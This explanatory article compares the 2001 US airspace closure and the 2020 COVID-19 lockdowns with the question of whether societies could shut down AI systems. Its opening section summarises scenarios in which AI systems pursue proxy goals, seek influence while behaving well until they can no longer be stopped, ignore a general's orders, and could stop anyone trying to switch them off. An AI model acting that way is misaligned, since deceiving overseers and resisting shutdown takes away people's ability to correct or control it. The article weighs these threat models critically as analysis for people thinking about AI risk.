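# Emergency shutdowns of whole societies, from the 2001 airspace closure to the COVID-19 lockdowns, and whether an AI threat would prompt one

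## What is the argument from past emergency shutdowns?

An emergency shutdown is a sudden halt, by order or by agreement, to an activity that a whole society relies on, in order to stop a danger. On 11 September 2001, after hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, the United States cleared civilian aircraft from its airspace within hours. In the spring of 2020, governments across much of the world tried to slow COVID-19 with lockdowns, which are orders that close most workplaces, schools or gatherings, or tell people to stay at home. The lockdowns lasted weeks or months.

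Some people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence find past emergency shutdowns encouraging. Societies gave up things they could hardly do without, despite enormous losses, because the danger had become plain. These writers suggest that societies might do the same with AI systems, even if they had come to depend on them heavily. This argument responds to an influential account of how AI might go wrong, in which dependence keeps people from pulling back.

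### A failure that nobody switches off

That account comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) offers a slower alternative to the familiar picture of a hostile machine that takes its makers by surprise. It starts from a limit of machine learning, which is that trial and error on a huge scale works well for goals that people can measure quickly and badly for other goals. This method can teach a system to lower the number of reported crimes, but preventing crime is different and harder. It can also teach a system to persuade voters, but not to help them work out whom to support.

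So people give the systems proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they want, and over time the proxies and the real goals diverge. Police forces hide their failures and suppress complaints, because the target was fewer complaints. For a while people notice such problems and fix them. Then the fixes become too complicated for humans to work out, so machines take over that job too, and they also pursue something easy to measure. The result is a gradual loss of control, in which people hand decisions to AI systems with the wrong aims until they can no longer take those decisions back.

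Early in the scenario, people don't switch the systems off because they are useful. People really are getting richer, and thoughtful observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, so a shutdown would give up definite benefits to end a disputed harm. A state that slows down also soon falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Later, the systems run so much of the economy, the police and the army that doing without them would take a large and expensive effort to rebuild human capacity. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this position to having delegated all the work to 100 billion employees. By then nobody else can do the work, and the systems could stop anyone who tried to shut them down.

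The second half of the essay adds a worse possibility. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these would behave well as long as doing so gained them influence. Once humans could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, the systems would lose that reason to behave well. A general might then issue an order that is not carried out.

Christiano was describing what failure would look like if it came, not the future he thought most likely. In the discussion under the essay, he wrote that in his median outcome people solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The essay is directly relevant to shutdowns because he says there may be no discrete point at which people broadly agree that things have gone badly wrong.

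### The case for a strong reaction

Stefan Schubert had published a reply before the essay was written. His 2016 paper, *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, uses "sleepwalk bias" to mean forecasters' tendency to underestimate how strongly people will react to an approaching disaster. Marx expected the ruling classes to let a revolution come. Others expected the world to run short of resources, or computers to fail en masse at the turn of the millennium. Schubert argues that people under pressure worked hard to avoid such outcomes, and that the forecasters hadn't accounted for this work. It is easier to extend a trend than to reason about how people will change it. Many predictions are also meant as warnings, and they leave out the condition "if nobody acts" because people respond more strongly without it.

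Readers gave counterexamples. Diplomats had more than a month in 1914 to stop the war and failed. The Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, and the crew still failed to fill the lifeboats. Schubert replied that he was claiming only that, on average, people predict sleepwalking more often than it occurs. One reader observed that checking this would require a representative sample of predicted disasters, and Schubert had only examples.

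COVID-19 was a much bigger example. On 27 February 2020, when the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 19% chance that the virus would spread to billions of people, Sammy Martin wrote that the months ahead would be partly a test run for an existential risk, meaning a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In June he reviewed how the test had gone in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (Martin, 2020). He conceded that most governments had prepared badly and acted late, but he had not expected them to respond so forcefully once they acted.

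Many others had not expected it either, and Martin collected their forecasts. Wei Dai, a contributor to the same online forum, had predicted on 1 March that between 190 and 760 million people would eventually die. The economist Robin Hanson warned on 19 March against high hopes for governments that copied only a few surface features of China's policy. Two months later, New Zealand and Germany had copied some of it and suppressed their first waves. Behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown to the necessary degree, but compliance was higher than expected. Tara Kirk Sell, a health-security researcher, admitted that she had doubted stay-at-home orders were possible in the United States.

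Martin himself raises a simpler explanation for some of these misses, which is that the disease was milder than early data implied. Those data suggested that 10 to 20% of infected people would need a hospital bed, but one of the Imperial College modellers later estimated 4.4%. A milder disease would make a forecast of mass death wrong whatever governments did. It cannot explain mistaken forecasts about what governments would order or whether people would obey, which are the forecasts that matter here. Still, Martin chose his examples after the event, and only a few months into the pandemic. They show that well-informed people can badly underestimate a reaction, but we don't know how often they do.

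Martin called what they had missed the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, or MNM effect, after a mock-Latin motto in Terry Pratchett's novel *The Last Hero*: "We who are about to die don't want to." It is a strong, short-lived reaction to imminent danger by people and governments that had failed to prepare for it. Official orders are only part of it, since foot traffic dropped steeply before lockdowns began, and also in places that never had one. In the United States, which had little national strategy, the epidemic hovered near the line between growth and decline. Martin took up a suggestion from the blog Slate Star Codex that a control system much like a thermostat was at work. Frightened people stayed in when cases rose and went out again when cases fell.

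Before the pandemic, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill had made a similar argument from self-interest. With 300 million Americans, he argued, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to three million expected deaths, so the United States should pay many trillions of dollars to remove it, even if it counted only the lives of current Americans. Toby Ord, also an Oxford philosopher, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, as Axios reported in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). Yet in an interview that Martin quotes, Ord took the measures of 2020, and the public's support for them, as a sign of "strengths we didn't know we had". He was more guarded in *Toby Ord* (2020), an interview with Kirsten Gronlund, where he said that humanity learns badly from catastrophes once the memory fades, and does even worse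 when the catastrophe has no precedent.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, applied the optimistic view to AI. He criticized what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity, which he found throughout the field's stories about the future. In one of these stories, by Marius Hobbhahn, someone uses an AI model to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had objected that people would react quite differently to the virus, because they understand oil spills, whereas this harm would come from a poorly understood technology that was growing more powerful every year.

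Barnett thought that the events of 2023 supported Schubert's argument. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held a summit, and leading scientists had signed a statement about extinction, while AI was still fairly harmless and had had little effect on the economy. He expected regulation to grow stricter as the systems grew more capable. He gave a 60 to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

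This forecast is about testing and regulation, which fall far short of a shutdown. Barnett himself worried that lawmakers would rush into bad rules. In replies to his essay, Harrison Durland feared that governments would delay action, water it down or divert it to lesser risks, and Ulrik Horn suspected that years of funding and advocacy had produced part of the political interest, in which case it was hardly spontaneous. Donald Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. The attention in 2023 was real evidence against the idea that nobody would notice, but it is much weaker evidence about what people will give up.

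### The limits Martin set

Martin acknowledged that his effect ends once the threat stops being imminent, and that it cannot produce anything that requires thinking ahead. Countries that did better than the United States, which fought the virus to a standoff, did so by adding some planning to the reaction. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same months. Governments had the earlier SARS epidemic to learn from and clear warning signs in February, but many wasted the month, and articles were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu in March. An AI danger that built up gradually could be neglected in the same way.

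The reaction can also be too weak or too late for the threat, which Martin illustrates with COVID-19. The basic reproduction number of a disease, R0, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. The actual number at a given time changes as people change their behaviour, and the epidemic grows when it is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Martin took R0 for COVID-19 to be 3 to 4. He argued that the late and clumsy measures of 2020 would have worked perfectly if R0 had been 1.5 to 2, and would clearly have been inadequate if it had been 8.

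His own figures allow a rough check. European lockdowns brought the reproduction number down to between 0.6 and 0.8, about a fifth of its starting value. Suppose, as a simplification, that the same measures would slow any virus in the same proportion. An R0 of 1.5 to 2 would then fall to 0.3 or 0.4, and a thousand cases would shrink to about five after five rounds of infection. An R0 of 8 would fall only to 1.6, and the thousand cases would grow to more than ten thousand over the same five rounds. An equally fast and forceful response could therefore succeed or fail depending on a property of the threat that people don't control.

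He also wondered whether the effect would appear for a danger with no precedent. Epidemics trigger old instincts about disgust and contamination, which a machine pursuing the wrong aim may not. Even so, he could imagine the effect occurring during a slow rise of AI. In his scenario, some warning sign worsens over a couple of years while a few safety researchers raise the alarm, officials reassure everyone, and people learn nothing from small disasters. Then attitudes change suddenly for no obvious reason and governments impose bans, either just before the crisis or possibly too late.

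Schubert had listed his own exceptions in 2016. He thought people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster when it arrives too fast, when it is hard to observe or uncertain, when more immediate concerns crowd it out, when conflict or free-riding hinders the response, and when the problem proves technically harder than it first looked. His examples of the hard-to-observe kind were the financial crisis and, "possibly", artificial general intelligence.

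### The argument in premises

The argument below is a rough reconstruction from the writings of Schubert, Martin and Barnett, none of whom sets it out formally. It uses the 2001 airspace closure as a second case alongside the pandemic.

1. In 2001 and 2020 people and governments halted activities they depended on, at great cost, once they recognised a serious danger.
2. Informed observers tend to underrate such reactions beforehand, so the fact that a shutdown looks unthinkable today is weak evidence that it will never happen.
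3. If AI systems were slipping out of human control, people would come to recognise a danger at least as serious.
4. When they did, they could still switch the systems off, and doing so would still remove the danger.
5. Therefore people would switch the systems off, whatever the cost, before they lost control for good.

The airspace closure and the lockdowns can support premises 1 and 2, but they cannot establish premise 3 or 4, which are claims about AI. Christiano's essay gives reasons to doubt both. While the proxies drift, incomes rise and the indicators look healthy, so people may never recognise the danger, as premise 3 requires. By the time armies ignore their orders, everybody recognises the danger, but premise 4 is false. The argument needs a period in between when the trouble is already obvious and AI can still be switched off.

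The argument also treats four conditions as one, though some could be met without the others. People would have to be willing to shut the systems down, be able to do so, act in time, and endure the shutdown for long enough.

The past shutdowns best support the claim that societies would be willing to accept one, though they involved a particular sort of danger. A vivid threat is one whose harm people can see and easily imagine happening to them, as with the burning towers or the crowded hospital wards. People fear a dread risk more than its statistical size warrants because it is catastrophic, uncontrolled and kills many at once. An AI-made virus might well be both, but a slow decline in the honesty of official statistics is neither. A reader of Martin's essay pointed out that self-interest matters too, since staying at home in 2020 protected the person who did it. A company that gave up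 its AI systems alone would bear the whole loss and be hardly any safer, which is the free-riding problem on Schubert's list.

Schubert (2023), in *Crises reveal centralisation*, makes the best case for optimism about governments' ability to act. He argues that governments look weaker than they are because they choose to leave companies alone in normal times. In the Second World War many of them took control of much of the economy, and during COVID-19 they drastically restricted business and personal liberty. He writes that the US government would act if it came to see an AI project as a security threat. That seems right about companies, but it is less clear about AI systems already spread through every office and ministry, because a shutdown order needs a control point, meaning a person, body or facility through which someone can stop an entire activity. Preparation also helps. Chatham House,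 in *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), concluded from case studies of earlier crises that governance created in a crisis works best when it can draw on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

Whether people would act in time depends largely on a warning shot, a limited disaster that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in 2017 that no event would ever serve as a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. Barnett replies that this argument assumed a small team would build the decisive system in a basement, whereas the actual technology is arriving in full view, over years. That reply doesn't resolve Christiano's worry. He also expects systems to fail visibly from time to time, but he notes that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one. The time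 to act could also be short. When the researcher Carl Shulman pressed him, Christiano estimated that perhaps something like a year would separate things going badly wrong from an outright takeover. Shulman doubted that the state in between would be stable, because people with reasonably trustworthy AI would use it to repair the damage, and people without it would soon lose everything.

The MNM effect helps least with the requirement to hold out, because Martin defines the reaction as short-lived. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, doubts that governments would do anything useful even at the start. Research would also continue while the machines were off. A later commenter on Martin's essay argued that last-minute restrictions would gain a few years at most, because better algorithms would let developers reach the same capabilities with the computing power they were still allowed.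 Unlike a lockdown, which can end when infections fall, a shutdown of AI systems with the wrong aims would have to last until somebody knew how to build ones with the right aims, and nobody can say how long that would take.

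## How was US airspace closed on 11 September 2001?

The United States closed its airspace in widening steps over about forty minutes. The first hijacked airliner hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. Regional closures followed just after 9:00, a national ban on take-offs at 9:25 and, soon after 9:42, an order for every aircraft in the air to land. These times come from *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a 2004 staff statement by the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks. According to the statement, air traffic managers took most of these steps without waiting for the heads of their agency.

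### From one region to the whole country

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controlled traffic through 22 regional centres, which often made decisions independently of one another. A Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, oversaw traffic nationwide, and FAA headquarters in Washington had authority over all of them. At 8:24 a hijacker on American Airlines Flight 11 said "We have some planes", but the controller at Boston Center couldn't make out the words. Seconds later the controller heard him telling people not to move, and at 8:28 Boston warned Herndon. The controller's manager sent a colleague to play back the tape of the first message, but Boston didn't confirm the word "planes" until 9:05, after a second airliner had hit the World Trade Center.

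Boston Center stopped departures from every airport in its area. New York Center declared "ATC zero", which meant that no aircraft could take off, land or pass through its airspace. At 9:08, according to the aviation trade paper AIN (2007), New York then issued a written order telling aircraft already in the air to leave, and extended the ban to flights heading there from the areas under Washington and Cleveland Centers. At 9:25 a manager at the Command Center in Herndon asked headquarters whether it wanted a nationwide ground stop, which holds departing aircraft on the ground. The Command Center ordered one while the executives were still discussing it.

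The closure came too late to keep the hijackers on the ground, because the last of their four flights, United 93, had taken off at 8:42. A warning might still have helped its crew. Boston Center told the pilots in its area to secure their cockpits and asked the Command Center in Herndon to alert aircraft nationwide. A commissioner at the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004) put that request at 9:16, twelve minutes before the hijackers seized United 93. The Commission's staff found no evidence that Command Center managers told any centre to issue the alert, and the two managers who testified said they had never heard of the request.

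American 77 struck the Pentagon at 9:37:46. The Command Center in Herndon learned of it from television at 9:42. Its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, who was on his first day in the job, then ordered all FAA facilities to tell every airborne aircraft to land at the nearest airport. United 93 crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03, after its passengers fought back. About 4,500 other aircraft landed without incident.

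Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta said at the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2003) that controllers landed 700 flights within minutes and another 2,800 in the next 50 minutes. That was more than three-quarters of the total in about an hour. Accounts differ on when they finished. Mineta said shortly after noon, the National Archives' Dwyre gives 12:16 p.m. in *Shutting Down the Sky*, and AIN reported an official time of 2:16 p.m. The gap of exactly two hours between the last two looks like an error, though AIN also had observations from the field that put the last landing in the continental United States at 2:07 p.m. Clearing the sky therefore took roughly two and a half to four and a half hours.

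### Who gave the order

Mineta told the Commission that he was in the White House emergency bunker, on the telephone to Jane Garvey, the head of the FAA, and Monte Belger, her acting deputy. He had reasoned that one crash is an accident, two are a pattern and three are "a program", so at about 9:45 he gave the FAA the final order to land all aircraft. In an earlier *Washington Post* account, which Green (2002) retold in *Slate*, Belger says that aircraft will land at their pilots' discretion, and Mineta swears at him and demands that they come down. Richard Clarke, the antiterrorism director at the National Security Council, also claimed some of the credit, writing that he had prompted the order by asking Garvey how long it would take to land every aircraft.

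Three members of the Commission's staff, Farmer, Azzarello and Kara, rejected these claims in *Real Heroes, Fake Stories* (2008). They wrote that Sliney gave the order on his own initiative after hearing about the attack on the Pentagon. They called the rival versions "heroic embellishment" and said they had often found that a surprising number of people remembered being responsible for something that went well that morning.

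The staff's version is better supported, because the staff had tapes and records from that morning, while Mineta spoke from memory. Even by his own timing, he gave his order a few minutes after Herndon saw the news from the Pentagon. His timing may also be wrong. He testified that he reached the bunker at 9:20 and, five or six minutes later, heard a young man telling the vice president how close an approaching plane was. A blog post, *9-11*, argues that his memory was off by an hour and that what he recalled fits the approach of United 93. If so, he reached the bunker after the landing order had gone out.

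Most likely, Mineta did tell the FAA to land every plane, and controllers were already doing it. Belger testified that people at the Department of Transportation were reaching the same conclusion at the same time as the managers in the field. There is a similar dispute over who banned take-offs. AIN attributed that ban to Garvey, acting at 9:26 after a verbal order from Mineta. The popular version has lasted, and the obituary from the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, *Norman Mineta, Who Broke Many Barriers for Asian Americans in Politics, Dies*, still credited him with the grounding.

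At the 2004 hearing, Senator Slade Gorton suggested that Sliney had lacked the authority to ban take-offs or order planes to land. Sliney replied that he was responsible for the safe operation of the national airspace and believed he had the authority. He described the national ground stop as a natural extension of those already covering Boston, New York and most of the East Coast. He credited the landing order to the supervisors and specialists around him, who were "searching for something more to do" when the Pentagon was hit. Belger agreed that Herndon had the authority, since it made ground-stop decisions every day, though never on this scale. Sliney said that nobody had criticised him directly, although he had heard that someone was surprised.

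An operations manager, his staff and a cabinet secretary seem to have reached the same decision within minutes of each other. If the manager, Sliney, had hesitated, somebody else would very likely have given the order soon afterwards.

The FAA did far worse that morning with decisions that needed approval from senior officials. Under its hijacking protocol, a request for fighter aircraft went from headquarters to the Pentagon's command centre, then to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and back down through the military. At about 9:36, Cleveland Center, which was tracking United 93, asked whether anyone had requested fighters. Herndon answered that people well above them had to decide. Thirteen minutes later Herndon raised the matter with headquarters, and an official there replied that everybody had just left the room. The military first heard about United 93 at 10:07, four minutes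 after it crashed.

Landing the aircraft needed no such chain of approvals. Sliney could give the order through facilities that took instructions from his centre every day.

### Why the aircraft came down

The Command Center was a control point, a single room through which managers could reach nearly every airliner over the country. Flights above 10,000 feet had to carry a transponder, which broadcasts a signal identifying the aircraft, and controllers were already talking to the crews by radio. AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001), written within two weeks of the attacks, describes airlines repeating the order to their own crews over company data links. Representatives of the airlines and of business aviation worked a few feet apart inside the Command Center.

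The order also required little change from most pilots. For most airliners, the first suitable airport was their original destination. Only three Southwest Airlines aircraft had to land somewhere else. Aircraft in flight have to land within hours anyway, so the order just made crews land sooner.

Control over small and private aircraft was weaker. The country had more than 15,000 airports without a control tower, and officials admitted they would struggle to stop small aircraft from taking off there and flying by sight. On 12 September two F-16 fighters escorted a Cessna to the ground in West Virginia. Once the government allowed a few private flights to reposition aircraft and crews, some operators gave false call signs to get around the rules. The closure also needed help from Canada, which took in more than 200 flights bound for the United States, while others turned back over the ocean.

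The government also had a Cold War plan to clear civilian aircraft from the sky if Soviet bombers came. The version in force in 2001 dated from 1971 and was called Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids, or SCATANA. According to the U.S. Marine Corps, the Defense and Transportation Departments and the Federal Communications Commission wrote it jointly to control air traffic and certain navigation aids in an emergency.

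The military had rehearsed such closures in 1960, 1961 and 1962, in three exercises called Sky Shield. Each grounded civilian aircraft across nearly all of the United States and Canada. Sky Shield II, in October 1961, lasted 12 hours and cancelled 2,900 passenger flights, with more than two months' notice. In November 1979 the government began putting SCATANA into effect by mistake, after someone mistook a simulated attack on a computer tape for a real attack. It cancelled the alert within six minutes.

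AIN first reported that officials had followed SCATANA in 2001 without invoking it, but was more sceptical in a follow-up article. The grounding did resemble the plan, but FAA officials probably didn't know the plan existed, and the agency later had to fetch it from its archives. Command Center staff said they had improvised.

The military used part of SCATANA, mainly to decide who could fly again. According to *Command Cells Speed Airspace Reactivation*, a 2002 *Aviation Week* article, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which guards the continent's airspace, announced that the plan was not in force but that it was using the plan's priority codes to approve flights. The FAA told The Register (2001) that it had not taken one of SCATANA's main measures, switching off navigation aids. Daily practice with ground stops therefore explains more of the shutdown's speed than SCATANA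 does, even though the plan resembles what happened. SCATANA's successor, the *Plan for the Emergency Security Control of Air Traffic (ESCAT)*, has been in the Code of Federal Regulations since 2006.

### Reopening and compensation

The full closure to commercial passengers lasted a little over two days. On 12 September the government let airlines move empty aircraft and crews, and let diverted flights continue to their destinations. At 11 a.m. on 13 September Mineta reopened the system to commercial aviation, but only at airports that met an 11-point security standard. The FAA listed fewer than 100 such airports that morning and at least 200 by mid-afternoon. About 250 commercial and cargo flights were in the air at 4:30 p.m., on a weekday that would normally have had some 40,000 in total over the day. That evening Northwest Airlines stopped flying again after security scares.

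Private flying resumed more slowly. By 17 September private pilots could fly under instrument rules, which require a flight plan and contact with controllers, but a week after the attacks they could fly by sight only over Alaska. Crop-dusters returned on 14 September. The FAA grounded them two days later, citing credible threats that someone might use them to spread chemicals, and let most of them fly again on 18 September. Reagan National Airport, across the river from Washington, stayed shut until October.

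A week after the attacks, only 60% of commercial flights had returned. Most large airlines said they would cut their schedules by about a fifth. Continental said it would lay off 12,000 people, and US Airways 11,000, a quarter of its workforce. Midway Airlines, already bankrupt, announced within 12 hours of the attacks that it was closing, and laid off its remaining 1,700 employees. American carriers ended 2001 with net losses of roughly $8 billion. The airspace closure caused only part of those losses, because the industry had been losing money before September and many passengers stayed away after the attacks.

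Members of the House introduced a $15 billion rescue for airlines two days after the attacks, and President Bush signed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act on 22 September, 11 days after the shutdown began. The Act offered airlines up to $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, limited their liability for the attacks, and created a compensation fund for the victims and their families. The cash covered losses from the grounding order and further losses that the attacks caused before the end of the year.

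### People who drove instead

Many travellers kept avoiding planes after flights resumed. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer suspected that some of them were driving instead and dying in crashes, since driving is much more dangerous per mile. In 2004 he compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the same months of the previous five years. He estimated about 350 extra deaths, more than the number who died aboard the four hijacked aircraft. In 2006 he extended the comparison to a full year. Traffic on interstate highways had risen, fatal crashes had exceeded the earlier average in every month, and he raised his estimate to about 1,500 deaths.

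In 2009, the economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon produced higher estimates using a statistical model that accounted for long-term trends, weather, road conditions and other influences on road deaths. They attributed 327 deaths a month in late 2001 to travellers' response to the attacks, and as many as 2,300 in total as the effect faded. At that monthly rate, nearly a thousand people would have died in three months, almost three times Gigerenzer's first estimate. Neither method can identify the people who would otherwise have flown. Both infer the deaths from the gap between the actual toll and an expected one, so the estimates depend heavily on how researchers calculate the expected toll.

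Researchers also dispute the cause. Jenny Su and colleagues argued in 2009 that the increase in road deaths was concentrated in the Northeast, and attributed it to stress and impaired driving near the site of the attacks. In a 2012 reply, Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer compared states and found that opportunities to drive predicted the extra driving and the extra deaths better than closeness to New York did. This supports the idea that people had switched from planes to cars, though stress could still account for some of the deaths.

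Nearly all of these deaths came after the airspace had reopened, so they should not be attributed to the closure. They are better evidence of the fear of flying that the four hijackings caused. People changed their behaviour for months without being ordered to, and some of them probably died as a result.

### What the closure tested

About 1.6 million passengers flew on a typical weekday before the attacks. They had no say in the grounding, and no practical way to resist it once controllers and airlines had stopped the flights. Some found other ways to travel. Amtrak resumed its trains by 6 p.m. on the first day and carried nearly twice its usual load. If the closure had lasted for months, people would have had to give up journeys and jobs that depended on flying, and we don't know how long they would have tolerated that. Pressure to reopen began within about a week. The business aviation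 association asked its members to write to officials and phone them to demand full access to the airspace, and crop growers predicted disease and shortages if their aircraft stayed on the ground.

It's also hard to say what the closure achieved. Mineta told the Commission that evidence of further planned hijackings was "speculative at best", and that nobody could claim to have stopped one. Officials acted on suspicion rather than proof, but that doesn't make the order a mistake. At 9:42 nobody could rule out a fifth hijacking, and grounding everything for a day or two would do much less harm than another attack could.

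The case is therefore good evidence that people who already run a system, and know they are allowed to stop it, can do so within hours of recognising a danger. It is much weaker evidence that a society will accept heavy losses for a long time, because the full closure was short and the government soon offered to cover much of the airlines' loss. The government also let airlines fly again on the third day, relying on an 11-point security check rather than waiting until flying was safe from terrorists.

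## How did governments decide on the lockdowns of 2020?

The managers who emptied American airspace in 2001 were extending a routine procedure, since they held aircraft on the ground somewhere almost every day, but nobody had a routine for closing most of a country's schools and workplaces. China sealed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020, and Boris Johnson told the British to stay at home two months later, on 23 March. For much of those two months, advisers to European governments believed that a democracy couldn't impose a lockdown, or couldn't sustain one for long enough.

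### From Wuhan to Lombardy

Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, was one of those advisers. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, told Britain's pandemic inquiry that governments could choose between two strategies. Suppression pushes the reproduction number below 1, so the epidemic shrinks. Mitigation slows the virus without stopping it, so the peak is later and lower and hospitals are more likely to cope.

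British planning before 2020 considered only mitigation, with temporary measures that would leave daily life as normal as possible. Planners reserved suppression for small outbreaks that health workers could still eliminate, as they had with SARS. Ferguson can't recall any discussion with British or American officials about suppressing an established epidemic for months.

At first he doubted that even China's measures would push the reproduction number below 1, but by the third week of February the Chinese figures had convinced him that they had. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* puts the number in Wuhan as low as 0.4. It was still unclear whether an elected government could do the same. On 21 February Italy reported a cluster of cases in Lombardy, and the authorities there ordered people to stay at home.

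Ferguson later described the effect to *The Times*, in an interview quoted in Townhall's *Savor Our Victory Over the Establishment* (2020). He said China was a communist one-party state, and "we couldn't get away with it in Europe, we thought." He added, "And then Italy did it. And we realised we could." Townhall, an American conservative site, took this as proof that officials had seen a chance to grab power.

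His emails from the time don't fit that reading, and they show that he changed his mind less abruptly than the interview suggests. On 21 February he warned the government's chief advisers that Britain needed its own strategy or risked being "bounced" into copying Italy, which he then thought would be unsustainable and very expensive. On 10 March he wrote to an official in Downing Street that shutdowns could do more harm than the disease, and that nobody knew whether Britain could sustain them for the many months before a vaccine arrived. Italy had persuaded him that a European government could order a lockdown, but he wasn't yet persuaded that Britain should order one.

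Italy extended its lockdown to the whole country on 9 March. Ireland followed on 12 March, Albania and Poland on the 13th, Spain on the 14th, Serbia on the 15th, and Austria, the Czech Republic and Lithuania on the 16th, according to *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, a modelling study of the English lockdown.

### A forecast that Britain filed as a worst case

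By 10 February, Ferguson's team had a fairly accurate estimate of how deadly the virus was. Twelve flights had taken foreigners home from Wuhan between 29 January and 8 February, and health authorities had tested everyone on board, whether or not they felt ill. The results suggested that about 1% of people in the city were infected at the peak, so the official count included only about one infection in 19. The team estimated that about 18% of the people China was counting as cases would die. Dividing by 19 gives slightly under 1% of everyone infected. After adjusting for Britain's older population, the team settled on 0.9%, with a range from 0.4% to 1.4%.

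If nobody is immune and nobody acts, a virus this contagious infects about 80% of the population. In a country of 67 million, a fatality rate of 0.9 to 1% then means roughly half a million deaths. At a fatality rate of 0.1%, about 50,000 people would have died, and Ferguson says mitigation would have been a more viable choice.

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a group of outside scientists that advises the British government, took more than two weeks to accept 1% even as a planning assumption, and did not fully approve it until 10 March. It also labelled the figure a "reasonable worst case", and its minutes of 3 March recorded that the real rate was likely to be lower. Ferguson disagreed, and he suspects that the label led officials to expect a milder outcome than the models projected. Later studies put the rate in Britain's first wave at about 1%.

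Britain also couldn't tell how far the virus was spreading within the country. On 11 February SAGE recorded that all eight confirmed patients had caught it abroad. This was bound to be true, because only people who had recently travelled to a high-risk area qualified for testing. As late as 6 March, a detailed list of 116 British cases included only eight people who were neither travellers nor contacts of travellers.

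Advisers had other reasons to hold back from suppression. On 25 February Ferguson's team told SAGE that strict measures might bring the reproduction number below 1, but that the virus would spread again once the government lifted them. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, replied that pushing the epidemic into the autumn or winter might make it worse, because hospitals are busiest then. SAGE therefore spent the next two weeks looking for measures that would flatten the first peak without causing a second. The New Statesman described herd immunity, the point when enough people are immune to stop the virus spreading widely, as a secondary objective of this policy and never its core. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, told The Political Quarterly that between 9 and 16 March the scientists were looking for a policy that didn't close the whole economy, which he thought was reasonable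 to attempt.

Doubts that the public would comply also weighed against suppression. The health secretary had asked for behavioural advice early, and the head of the Behavioural Insights Team told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he became formally involved on 14 February. The behavioural scientists who expected the public to disobey a strict lockdown believed, according to Martin, that other European governments were locking down mainly to show solidarity. Ferguson considers behavioural predictions in those weeks as uncertain as his own field's. But in his account, fear of a second wave did at least as much as fear of disobedience to keep the government from considering suppression.

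On 10 March, Ferguson asked the Downing Street officials at a SAGE meeting whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. Three days later, he asked National Health Service (NHS) representatives whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation plans, even with every extra bed they could find, and they said no. He had heard NHS staff say so informally, but never on the record. A summary paper for SAGE had forecast on 3 March that demand for beds would greatly exceed supply, so the government had this information ten days before the NHS representatives confirmed it.

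### Report 9 and the steps to 23 March

Imperial published its projections on 16 March in a paper known as Report 9. If nobody did anything, it projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Mitigation would roughly halve the British toll, to about 250,000, but at the peak patients would still need about eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide in an emergency. Imperial assumed that 4.4% of infected people would go to hospital and that 30% of those would need intensive care, or about 1.3% of everyone infected. Report 9 concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy, but warned that it would have profound social and economic effects and might not succeed in the long run.

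In *Disregard of the empirical; optimism of the will* (2022), the lawyer David Campbell and the economist Kevin Dowd call lockdown the worst government failure in peacetime history and say that the report's figure of 510,000 deaths rests on absurd assumptions about an event with zero probability. They have a point about the no-action scenario, since people would have begun to avoid one another as deaths mounted, and the model left that out. Ferguson replies that modellers always include such a baseline because without it they can't measure the benefit of acting, and that nobody had a validated model of how people would become cautious on their own.

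His colleague Steven Riley did try to include it. In a paper that modellers advising the government discussed on 11 March, he argued that frightened people would partly suppress the epidemic themselves and stretch it over as much as 18 months, with 400,000 to 1.7 million deaths. Ferguson thought there was little historical evidence for such a long epidemic. He points to Bulgaria, which had largely lifted its restrictions by the autumn of 2020 and then lost about 0.25% of its population in two months and another 0.2% the following spring. That is well short of the nearly 0.8% of the British population that Report 9 projected would die if no action were taken, but it makes "zero probability" hard to defend.

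The report erred in both directions. It assumed that young children caught the virus as easily as adults, and it overestimated how many patients would need hospital care and how long they would stay in intensive care. It also underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and how far the epidemic had already advanced. Correcting these errors would not have made mitigation workable. Deaths in the model rise in proportion to the fatality rate, and Ferguson says that hospitals would have been overwhelmed even at a rate of 0.3%.

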